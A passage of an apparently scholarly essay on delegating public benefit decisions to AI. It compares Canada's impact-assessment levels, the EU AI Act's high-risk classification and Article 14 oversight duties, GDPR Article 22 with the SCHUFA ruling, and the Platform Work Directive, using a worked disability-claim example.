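The proposal requires agencies to justify using an algorithm but not to justify their existing practice. If the algorithm would wrongly refuse fewer people than caseworkers do, delaying it for a year of experiments means more people are wrongly refused in the meantime. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform in other ways. That is true, but it would be fairer to make the agency measure its caseworkers by the same standard and publish both results.

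### What administrative law adds

Administrative law, the law on how public bodies use their powers, has long dealt with delegating decisions to people with more expertise. Caputo draws lessons from American administrative law for people who use AI to help govern AI, though he calls his analysis preliminary. Several of these lessons also apply to a benefits office.

When Congress gives an agency power, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and must be especially explicit about questions of major significance. Caputo suggests that grants of authority to AI systems should be similarly specific and limited, with some matters reserved to people. An instruction to "reduce improper awards" would fail this test because it would leave the program to determine what counts as improper.

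A related rule of administrative law limits sub-delegation. An official given a power by parliament generally can't pass it to somebody else unless the law allows it. If the statute says that an officer must assess the claimant, the office may lack the authority to let a program do so, however accurate the program is.

American courts make agencies give their true reasons and consider the whole record, and they also rule on how far an agency may interpret its own powers. In 2024, the US Supreme Court decided that judges had deferred too much to agencies' readings of the statutes that empower them. Caputo presents this as a dispute about how much independence an expert body should have. The natural parallel for the office is that an AI agent preparing claims shouldn't interpret the limits of its own authority.

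People affected by a rule may also know things its authors don't, which is one reason American agencies have to invite comments on new rules. Before the benefits office let an agent close files after two weeks, patients could have told the office that hospital letters take three weeks to arrive.

A legislature can take back a power it has delegated, and the office should be able to do the same. To take a task back from software, it needs caseworkers who can still assess a claim unaided, records they can read, a contract it can leave, and a named official who has the authority to suspend the program. Centrelink made this harder for itself when it closed down its older checks, because it then had no tested procedure to go back to.

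### Canada's four levels

Canada has put some of these ideas into practice through the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment and publish the results before a system goes into use. The EU's AI Act also requires some bodies to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights beforehand, but the Canadian assessment directly determines how involved a person must be in the decision.

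The assessment is a questionnaire with weighted answers. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the resulting level reflects effects such as those on people's economic interests, how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them, as well as the context and the data. Each level has its own duties. As the directive stood in April 2024, the main differences were these:

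| Level | Score | Typical effects | Expert review | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | None | The program alone |
| 2 | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert | The program alone |
| 3 | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person, with set points for intervening earlier |
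| 4 | 76–100% | Very high; permanent and irreversible | At least two experts | A person, with set points for intervening earlier |

Human involvement changes only once as impact rises, between levels 2 and 3. Levels 3 and 4 differ in other ways, such as who approves the system. At both levels, anyone the department refuses a benefit must receive a meaningful explanation with the decision.

The directive avoids two weaknesses of the policies Green criticised. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it also applies when a program only assists an officer who makes the final decision. A department also can't lower a system's level by carrying out the safeguards that the level requires, so promising to appoint a reviewer, for example, doesn't turn a high-impact system into a moderate one. But the directive still relies on the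 human decision-maker at levels 3 and 4, and Green would want evidence that that person improves the result.

Winning an appeal wouldn't undo an eviction, so the capacity score in the disability claim would probably reach level 3. The program could sort, summarise, score and recommend. A caseworker would have to make the final decision and be able to step in at fixed points beforehand, such as after the summary. At least one outside expert would have to review the system.

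A separate program that only granted claims might be rated no higher than level 2, and could then grant them without a caseworker. Sorting the forms looks like level 1, but the office has to be careful about assessing the sorting program as a project of its own. The program would then need no expert review, although it can end a claim by marking it "incomplete". The level depends on honest answers about what happens to the files after sorting.

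### Objections

Public bodies may end up approving their own systems. Canadian departments answer the questionnaire themselves, and under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* they also choose their reviewers. In the April 2024 text, the department's own head approved a level 3 system, while the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, approved a level 4 system. A department whose system scores 52 per cent therefore has a reason to change some answers to lower the score. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments approve the assessment as well as complete and publish it, which adds an approval step but doesn't make the assessment more independent.

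An outside auditor would help more. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider giving some body the power to audit automated decisions, and that agencies open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. But auditors depend on what officials tell them, and in 2017 one official misled the Ombudsman. Democratic approval can also fail to protect claimants. The Dutch parliament shared responsibility for the harsh law, and voters who don't claim benefits may approve a program that refuses too many people who do.

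Evidence gathered in advance also goes out of date. Two rounds of experiments might take a year, by which time the supplier may have replaced the model. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. That doesn't cover a sudden change outside the system, such as a hospital's new letter template. The Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists periodic review among the challenges. Approval could instead expire after a fixed time, or earlier if a panel checked randomly chosen claims and found accuracy below an agreed level. The yearly cost would be unwelcome to an agency that bought the program to save money.

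Finally, an institution that justifies a system in general hasn't considered any particular claimant. If a council approves a program knowing that it wrongly refuses 12 people in 1,000, it has accepted those 12 refusals without knowing whose they will be. The report that justified the program doesn't get the warehouse worker his benefit. Prior approval and individual appeals correct different mistakes. In Robodebt, tribunals cancelled individual debts, but the formula stayed in use. The Royal Commission therefore asked for a clear route to review as well as published rules, and said the agency should generally stop recovering a debt while the person disputes it. The equivalent for someone still waiting for a first payment would be provisional benefit during the appeal, which would be expensive because the office couldn't always recover the money from people who lost.

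## How EU law sorts the steps of a decision

Canada scores each system by its likely effects, and the score determines how much a person must do. The EU's AI Act starts with a system's purpose. It bans a few uses and applies its main duties to a list of others, which it calls high-risk. It exempts some listed systems because they contribute too little to the decision. Most software is neither banned nor listed.

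The Act covers only AI systems, roughly meaning software that infers from its inputs how to produce a prediction, recommendation or decision. In Jackson Lewis' *Five Steps For Amended EU AI Act Compliance (Podcast)* (2026), the French lawyer Éric Le Quellenec says that a spreadsheet that filters candidates by years of experience isn't AI, but a tool that learns from past hiring decisions to rank applicants is. By that test, the Act would probably not have covered the Robodebt calculation, which divided a year's income by 26, despite the harm it did. It probably wouldn't cover a simple check of whether the warehouse worker has paid contributions in two of the last three years either.

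### Predicting crime from a profile

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The ban most relevant to delegation is Article 5(1)(d), which prohibits using AI to assess or predict the risk that someone will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling that person or on their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, reliability or likely behaviour. The Act's preamble gives nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that can't justify such a prediction by themselves.

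The ban has an exception for systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, provided the assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". Suppose the police have footage of a man loading stolen goods into a van. The exception could cover software that helps a detective connect him with other thefts. It could not cover software that picks him out of the population because he is in debt and lives in a certain district, even if a detective reviews the result, because the facts must exist before the software is used.

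The word "solely" makes the ban narrow. A system that combines a profile with a record of past offences can fall outside the ban and be classed as high-risk instead, because the high-risk list includes systems that assess the risk of offending. This gives developers a reason to add a factual input or two, and the Act doesn't specify how much those inputs must contribute.

The ban applies even to accurate systems, so on this point the Act is consistent with the view that some delegations should be refused however well the machine performs. But the Act doesn't reserve the prediction for people. A detective who suspects a man because of his debts and his address doesn't breach the Act, though doing so may break other laws.

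### Which uses are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. To be high-risk under Annex III, a system must match one of the listed uses, not just fall within one of the areas. A system can also be high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, but this has little relevance to a benefits office.

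Point 5(a) of the list covers AI that public authorities, or companies acting on their behalf, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, give invalidity benefits as an example, so the disability claim falls under point 5(a).

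The guidelines will not bind anyone even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. For now, they are the best indication of how regulators will read the Act. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), dated 12 November, still refers to a draft, so some of the examples below may change.

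A system's class depends on its intended purpose. The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, sets out that purpose in its instructions, contracts and advertising. A provider can't avoid the high-risk class by excluding high-risk uses in the small print while promoting them in its sales material. The deployer, which uses the system, can also change its class. If the benefits office buys a general writing tool and uses it to score claimants, the office may take on the provider's duties.

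The list has no exception for programs that can only grant claims. The European Commission treats them as high-risk, like programs that can refuse claims, partly because a mistaken grant can lead the authority to reclaim the money later. That is a sound reason to check the awards these programs make. In Canada, a program that could only grant claims might be rated low enough to work without a caseworker.

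Fraud prediction is harder to classify. The Commission gives the example of a system that scores applicants for social housing or unemployment benefit, using demographic, behavioural and financial data to predict fraud or long-term dependency. It calls the system high-risk, unless it counts as banned social scoring. The Commission doesn't mention the ban on crime prediction in this example, although benefit fraud is a crime in many countries and much of the data describes personal characteristics. An office would want to know whether that ban applies before buying such a tool, because the high-risk rules would allow it with safeguards.

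### Why adding a reviewer does not help

According to the Commission, a supplier can't avoid high-risk status by having a caseworker approve every result. Whether a system belongs on the high-risk list depends only on its purpose, which a person's involvement doesn't change. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk status, so it can't also be a way of avoiding that status. For listed systems, these duties apply from 2 December 2027.

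In one of the Commission's examples, which resembles the Dutch childcare model, a system checks applications for sickness benefit for irregularities and flags some for investigation. A case handler then decides whether there was fraud. The system is high-risk because the flag determines who faces delay, suspension or closer scrutiny. Dutch officials also did the rest of the work themselves, but this did not help the families whom the model selected.

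The Act thereby avoids a weakness that Green found in many earlier policies, which restricted a system only when nobody took part in the decision. But the human role still matters under the exemptions, where a provider may cite what people will do to show that the system's own task is minor.

### The Article 6(3) filter

Article 6(3), which lawyers call a filter, exempts systems on the list that pose no significant risk, including by not "materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A provider has to show that its system meets at least one of four conditions, and under the European Commission's reading there is no further test of how much harm the system could do. The Commission wants the conditions read narrowly because each one removes protections for fundamental rights.

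#### A narrow procedural task

The first condition covers work such as reformatting data or putting documents into fixed categories. A program that sorts school applications by the grade applied for qualifies, because it doesn't assess whether any child is suitable. A program also qualifies if it scans visa files, turns them into searchable text, puts passports and itineraries into separate folders, and marks exact duplicates.

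The visa program loses the exemption if it hides documents, ranks them by merit, labels some as "less useful" or comments on the applicant's credibility. An applicant whose best evidence is labelled "less useful" would see these functions as part of the judgement, even if a supplier could see them all as filing.

The Commission also thinks a program could qualify if it spots incomplete forms so that the authority can return them for correction. That seems harmless as long as the claimant gets the form back and has time to complete it. If the benefits office instead closes claims marked "incomplete", it is hard to call the task procedural.

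#### Improving completed human work

Under the second condition, the system may only refine the result of work a person has already finished. It may flag contradictions in a finished document, link conclusions to the evidence for them, or make the wording clearer. It must not produce a substantially different answer or change anyone's legal or economic position.

For example, a program could point out that the caseworker's refusal letter gives the wrong date for a scan, but it would no longer qualify if it proposed an award instead of the refusal. This also affects a safeguard that supporters of reserved decisions might like, in which the program checks each refusal against its own result and prompts the caseworker to look again if the two differ. Such a program has to evaluate the man's eligibility, so it is high-risk even though its purpose is to protect him. The office may still use it,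 but with all the duties that come with high-risk status.

#### Detecting patterns in past decisions

The third condition allows a system to compare completed decisions with earlier ones, for example to find an anomaly in a teacher's grading. The Commission sets three limits. The human assessment must be finished, the system must not work out its own criteria from old decisions and propose a new result, and nobody may change the original assessment because of the comparison without a proper human review. The reviewer should get an explanation of the discrepancy as well as an alert, and consider the original evidence.

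In one example close to the benefits office, a system analyses past eligibility checks for quality control, without proposing outcomes on live claims or evaluating staff. Such a system could show that one team's refusals for back injuries had doubled since the spring. No caseworker can see this kind of harm in a single file, and the exemption makes it easier to detect.

#### A preparatory task

The fourth condition covers work done before the assessment begins, such as indexing, searching and linking files. The Commission's example is a system that gives a benefits officer references to the relevant legal provisions, information on jurisdiction and possibly internal guidance. The system doesn't analyse the claim, so the officer still has to work out how the law applies to it.

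A chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular claimant's eligibility is high-risk. If she asks whether a man who can sit for forty minutes satisfies the statute's section on spinal injuries, the answer gives her most of a decision, whereas asking which section deals with spinal injuries gets her only a reference.

In the Commission's view, a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case can never be preparatory, because it plays a decisive role. Some caseworkers ignore recommendations, so a recommendation is not always decisive in practice. But the rule makes sense for classifying products, because the supplier has to classify the system before anyone uses it, when nobody can know how often caseworkers will follow its recommendations.

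### Profiling and linked systems

The filter doesn't apply to a system on the list that profiles people, whichever condition the system meets. Predicting people's ability to do a task is profiling, but sorting them by age or height isn't necessarily. The capacity score is clearly profiling, because it uses a man's medical data to evaluate how much he can work.

The rule protects the people who make decisions as well as those affected by them. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for departures from a company's usual hiring pattern and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics in the process. It might have met the third condition, but it remains high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. The program that compares teams in the benefits office would also be high-risk if it started rating individual caseworkers.

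Suppliers might also try to divide a high-risk system into harmless parts. For example, a package might have four modules, which convert letters to text, extract the medical findings, score the claimant and recommend an outcome. The first module, and perhaps the second, might qualify for exemption if sold alone. The European Commission would assess the package as one system, because its joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. It would treat an AI agent that carries out a chain of small actions the same way. A part stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't structure or feed into the outputs that influence the case.

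This ruling works well when software connects the parts, but it is less clear how it applies when the caseworker connects them. Suppose the office buys a summary tool from one company and a scoring tool from another, and neither tool uses the other's output. The caseworker reads the summary to check the score. Together, the tools shape her decision as much as a linked package would, but each supplier can say that its product stands alone.

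Providers decide for themselves whether the filter applies. They must write down their reasons before the system goes on the market and register it in an EU database. Regulators can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. This process has the same weakness as Canada's questionnaire, because the body that benefits from a lower classification gives the answers. An office can at least check the database to see whether its supplier has claimed an exemption.

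### The medical summary

The European Commission exempts programs that summarise medical reports for a caseworker because they only condense existing information and the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This is the Commission's least convincing example about benefits. A visa program can't label a document "less useful", but leaving something out of a summary amounts to the same judgement without the label. If the summary omits the pain specialist's letter, the caseworker has no particular reason to look for it.

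The exemption depends on her reading the reports, but it also frees the system from the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight. Those duties might have pushed the office to give her more time. With eight minutes to read forty pages, she will probably rely on the summary even though the instructions tell her to read the reports, so the exemption's condition probably won't be met. The Commission could address this by requiring the summary to link each statement to its page and list the documents it didn't use. She might still not open them, but she would know what the summary left out.

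### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ..." if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The processing doesn't have to involve AI, so a calculation like Robodebt's could fall under Article 22.

There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records. A solely automated decision may be based on such data only with safeguards, and only if the person explicitly consents or a law that serves a substantial public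 interest allows it. A disabled man who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent, so the benefits office would need such a law.

If a caseworker signs each refusal, an office could argue that Article 22, read literally, does not apply because no decision is solely automated. The AI Act blocks this manoeuvre. In December 2023 the Court of Justice also limited the argument in case C-634/21, about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and erase allegedly incorrect entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It maintained that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

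The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection. The agency, which knew how the score worked, would owe the applicant nothing under Article 22, while the lender would owe an explanation it usually couldn't give. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person affected invokes it.

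In the benefit claim, step 3 can be the decision even though someone else performs step 5. This reading is closer than the literal one to Herbert Simon's view that deciding is whatever narrows the options.

It is uncertain how strongly the caseworker must rely on the score for the ruling to apply. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time, but the Court of Justice did not set a percentage. As with automation bias, the rate of agreement alone wouldn't show how much she relies on the score. The case also involved a contract and two separate organisations. The judgment doesn't settle whether an office could avoid the ruling by calculating the score itself, though it would be strange if it could.

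Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions and weakens the test of necessity. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a compromise text among the member states appeared to have dropped the changes to Article 22 by March 2026.

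The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The summary in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* mentions no change to Article 22, although a short news report could easily omit one. Negotiations with the European Parliament were to begin once Parliament had its own position. On 25 November, Le Quellenec described the GDPR part of the package as still under negotiation, so the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment remained in force.

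### Decisions that platforms must leave to people

The Platform Work Directive of 2024, unlike the other two laws, simply requires a person to make certain decisions. It applies to companies such as food delivery and taxi platforms, which use software to assign jobs, monitor workers and sometimes dismiss them. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

Under Article 10, any decision that restricts, suspends or terminates a worker's contract or account, or does equivalent harm, "shall be taken by a human being". This rule protects self-employed workers as well as employees. Software may still assign the next delivery. Workers can also ask for an explanation of decisions that software took or supported, and have the platform review them.

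The directive also requires that the people who oversee the software have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, and it must involve their representatives.

The rule doesn't specify how much attention the human must give a case, so a platform could still employ someone to approve suspensions all day with little scrutiny of each. But it does require a human to decide a few specific outcomes, which neither the AI Act nor the GDPR does for benefits. A courier who loses his account has a right to a human decision under EU law, but if he claims disability benefit, national law may allow a program to refuse him, provided that law contains the safeguards the GDPR requires.

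Courts are a partial exception. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that help judges research facts and apply the law, and its preamble states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A preamble guides interpretation but creates no separate duty, so this statement is weaker than the directive's rule.

### The benefit claim, step by step

Under the Commission's draft, the seven steps would probably fall into these classes. The draft deals directly with most of the steps, but classifying steps 6 and 7 takes more guesswork.

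| Step of the claim | Probable class under the AI Act | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sorting the forms | Exempt, or not on the list if the program only picks the team | High-risk if it ranks claims by merit or urgency, or closes them |
| 2. Summarising the medical evidence | Exempt if the caseworker must review the reports | High-risk if the summary evaluates the claimant or feeds the score |
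| 3. Scoring capacity for work | High-risk, with no exemption because it profiles him | A reviewer changes nothing |
| 4. Recommending an outcome | High-risk | A reviewer changes nothing |
| 5. Deciding | High-risk, for awards as well as refusals | Fixed rules without inference may not count as AI |
| 6. Giving reasons | Exempt if the program only polishes reasons the caseworker has written | Probably high-risk if it works out the reasons from the file |
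| 7. Hearing an appeal | High-risk if it reassesses eligibility or helps a judge apply the law | Exempt if it only compares completed decisions |

Step 6 is hard to classify because a program could write the reasons after the caseworker has decided. If she chose "refuse" and left the program to find the reasons, it is better seen as evaluating eligibility, because she hadn't completed any reasons for it to improve. The supplier could still argue that nothing written after the decision influences the outcome, and the Commission gives no example that settles the question.

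Article 22 of the GDPR divides the steps differently from this table. It would apply to step 5 if no person took a real part in the decision, and to step 3 if the caseworker drew strongly on the score and a court extended the SCHUFA reasoning to public benefits. It generally does not apply to the exempt steps, unless the office treats an "incomplete" mark as the end of the claim.

### What the law measures

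Each law relies on a different mixture of function, context, level of intervention and impact.

| Factor | AI Act | GDPR Article 22 | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Helps decide who gets an exemption | Matters little, since any automated processing can count | Matters little for the reserved decisions |
| Context | Determines what is on the list | Matters mainly for the exceptions | Platform work only |
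| Level of intervention | Matters only for the exemption | Decisive, because of "solely" | A person must take the reserved decisions |
| Impact | Legislators judged it in advance for each use | Must be legal or similarly significant | Losing the account, or equivalent harm |

The AI Act's heavy reliance on context makes it predictable. A supplier can check whether deciding eligibility for public benefits is on the list without estimating how badly a refusal would hurt a particular person. But similar harms can get different treatment. If the warehouse worker had private insurance against losing his income, he could lose his home after a rejected claim just as he could after a refusal of public benefits. Yet the program that rejected his claim would probably not be on the list, because the only insurance uses it covers are risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance.

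The EU AI Act doesn't use reversibility as a separate criterion for classifying individual systems. The Commission considers it, among other factors, when proposing to add a use to the list of high-risk uses. But an office's system is classified the same way whether its refusals are easy to undo or appeals take two years. Canada's questionnaire includes a direct question about reversibility.

None of the three laws makes permission depend on whether the machine decides better than the people it replaces. A capacity score that wrongly refuses 12 people in 1,000 is high-risk under the AI Act, which doesn't cover caseworkers even if they wrongly refuse 20. The sorting rules also don't specify how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful grant. The supplier or the office still has to choose the cut-off, and moving it from one in six to one in two wouldn't change the system's class.

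## What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

The capacity score is high-risk whatever cut-off the office sets, so people must be able to oversee it. Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what that oversight involves. Other articles divide the work between the provider, which supplies the score, and the deployer, which is the benefits office.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It takes effect on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, which includes the capacity score, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). An amendment in July 2026 postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

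### The five paragraphs of Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, after that amendment. The first paragraph requires suppliers to design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when a system is used as intended and when it is misused in reasonably foreseeable ways. For example, a supplier can easily foresee that a caseworker with eight minutes for each claim may well start treating the score as the decision. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the supplier has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy, so a supplier can't compensate for an inaccurate score by adding a reviewer.

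Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, point out that many writers justify oversight as a protection of human autonomy, but that the Act doesn't state that purpose. Article 14 treats oversight as a way of reducing harm, much as supporters of shared decisions do, and doesn't mention respect. It therefore offers little help to a claimant who thinks he deserves a person's judgement even when the score is right.

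Under the third paragraph, the measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The supplier can build them into the system, specify them for the office to carry out, or do both. For example, the supplier could build in a screen that shows which letters the score relied on, and could tell the office to limit how many scores one person reviews in a day.

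The fourth paragraph lists five things that the system must enable reviewers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults, such as a run of low scores from one hospital;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether "40" means a 40 per cent chance of qualifying or 40 points of capacity for work;
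- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The safe state is fairly obvious for a factory robot but less so for a benefits program. If the office halts a program that pays existing claimants, some of them may miss their rent, so the safe state is probably to keep paying them while someone investigates.

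The Act does not list permitted reasons for using the fourth ability. An office that adopted the proposal to allow overrides only on a few fixed grounds could therefore have trouble reconciling it with the words "in any particular situation". Its position would be stronger if it let the reviewer override for any reason, asked her to record the reason, and later checked how often her overrides were right.

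Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight, which concern the reviewer's power, knowledge, self-control and intentions. The list in Article 14(4) covers power and knowledge well, but it covers self-control only by addressing automation bias and leaves out intentions.

The fifth paragraph applies only to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks faces out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each person misses one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 25. The benefit shrinks if the second person knows that a colleague has already confirmed the match.

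This double check doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to detention or, as in Detroit, to arrest, so the exception is available where a mistake may harm the person most. The exception has to come from the law, so a police force can't exempt itself merely because the check is inconvenient.

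### What the supplier and the office each have to do

| Article | Who must act | What it means for the capacity score |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Supplier | Make the score interpretable and describe the oversight measures in the instructions |
| 14 | Supplier | Design a system that people can effectively oversee |
| 26 | Office | Appoint suitable reviewers and support them |
| 27 | Office | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use |
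| 86 | Office | Explain an adverse decision to a claimant who asks |

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the office to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting the output. If the supplier knows that the score is less reliable for manual workers, the instructions are the natural place to say so.

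Under Article 26, the office must assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support", but it may otherwise organise the work as it likes. The Court of Justice had already been more specific about support in case C-817/19, on airline passenger data. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the court held that member states must give the officials who review individual cases clear and precise rules.

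This division leaves a gap, because the supplier chooses the oversight measures but the office knows the conditions in which people will use them. For example, the office might want each caseworker to form her own view of a claim before she sees the recommendation, which is impossible if the supplier's screen shows the recommendation first. Article 72 requires the supplier to monitor its system after the sale, so it may eventually learn of the problem. But Corrêa and colleagues find nothing in the Act that requires the supplier and the office to cooperate before the system is first used. They recommend that suppliers build flexible screens, and that offices test the oversight tasks before giving them to staff. The benefits office can write both into its contract with the supplier.

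As adopted in 2024, Article 27 requires public bodies, among others, to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The office would have to describe how and how often it will use the score, which groups the score may harm, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if the harm occurs, including how claimants can complain. It would then have to notify the regulator of the results. It wouldn't have to show that reviewers catch mistakes or get the regulator's approval, so Article 27 doesn't require the evidence and approval that Green wants before an agency uses an algorithm.

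After a decision has been made, Article 86 gives the warehouse worker the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the office relied on the score, and the decision significantly affects him in a way he believes harms his health, safety or fundamental rights. He might learn that his score fell just below the cut-off and that the caseworker gave it great weight. But he may not learn why the program gave him that score, because the office can explain only what the supplier has enabled it to understand. The article also covers only high-risk systems, so if an exempt summary tool left out his specialist's letter, an explanation of the score might never mention the omission.

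*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that an office can comply with Articles 14 and 26 and still make a solely automated decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. On the reasoning of the SCHUFA judgment, even a trained caseworker with full authority to override a score could follow it so closely that the score legally counts as the decision.

### The Spanish regulator's guide

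Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), has published a guide on how to put Article 14 into practice. The guide isn't binding, and AESIA planned to revise it after the amendment. In one of its two running examples, which is similar to the disability claim, a program proposes how much financial aid to give a poor family. The responsible official checks each proposal against what the authority knows about the family's income and circumstances.

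This official is a gate, as defined earlier, because no family gets aid without her approval. The guide generally recommends that a person approve each action by a high-risk system, even when there are many. It cautions against letting a system act first and having a person reverse its mistakes, because harm to fundamental rights is often hard to undo. This recommendation is stricter than Article 14, which requires people to confirm each output only for remote biometric identification.

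To counter automation bias, the guide suggests a "forced error" mode in which the program deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In the aid example, the program proposes a range of amounts that doesn't fit the family's income and needs. The official has to notice the error, mark the proposal as wrong and give the right range. The supplier provides this mode, and the office uses it before launch and in training. The mode runs only in a test environment, because a deliberate error in live work could harm a family.

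A test of this kind can show whether an official is able to catch a mistake, which is more than a training certificate shows. But people who know they are being tested tend to pay attention, so the test can't show whether she will catch one late in an ordinary workday. The office could get closer to ordinary conditions by mixing invented claims, with no payment attached, into the daily queue.

The guide also recommends that the system record both its proposal and the official's final decision. The benefits office could then count overrides and send a sample to its panel of assessors. Families who are refused should get a plain-language explanation of why, and of the circumstances in which they would have qualified. If the warehouse worker learns that he would have qualified had he been unable to sit for more than thirty minutes, he knows which fact to contest.

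The guide also recommends training staff and assessing them at the end. In its other example, an insulin pump, this training needs particular care whenever a new version arrives. The guide further recommends an immediate shut-off and a plan for continuing the service while the system is off. For the benefits office, this means keeping caseworkers who can assess a claim unaided.

### Standards and further guidance

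Suppliers will mostly rely on harmonised standards, technical documents that turn the Act's requirements into specifications. A supplier that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that this standard was still a working draft in early 2026 and had not reached public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. To save time, the standards bodies decided that six of the most delayed drafts could go straight to publication after a positive vote, and they aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026. Even if they meet that target, suppliers will have about a year to adapt before the rules for benefits systems apply. An international standard with guidelines on human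 oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in preparation.

The Act also provides for Commission guidelines on how to apply the requirements for high-risk systems. The draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 instead cover which systems are high-risk.

In the same month, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, issued a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions. The EDPS calls for formal and fail-safe oversight where the risks to people are high, and accepts lighter arrangements where they are low (EDPS, 2026). The checklist is addressed to EU bodies, but the law firm DLA Piper considers it useful to other organisations too. A benefits office could use it as a starting point, but following it doesn't prove compliance with Article 14.

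### Whether awareness of automation bias is enough

Article 14 requires the system to enable reviewers "to remain aware" of automation bias, but it doesn't directly require anyone to reduce it. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the drafting history barely explains why the legislators chose this one. An opinion of the European Parliament referred to experiments on automation bias, but the final Act doesn't refer to any.

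They also find that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the two that should bear it. Article 14 imposes it only on the supplier, who controls the screen and the instructions. The design of the screen can contribute to automation bias, but so can tiredness, workload, training and the social environment, and the office controls most of these.

A supplier might then do the minimum and display a message each morning warning caseworkers not to trust the score too much, which they would soon click away. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the first paragraph of Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so a warning that changes nothing doesn't comply. They also think it plausible to read Article 26 together with Article 14. On that reading, the office would have to address the causes of overreliance that it controls, because it cannot give reviewers the "necessary support"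 while ignoring a risk named in the Act.

This seems the better reading, because otherwise the word "effectively" would add nothing. But it is two scholars' interpretation, and suppliers can cite the narrower wording until a court or a standard settles the question.

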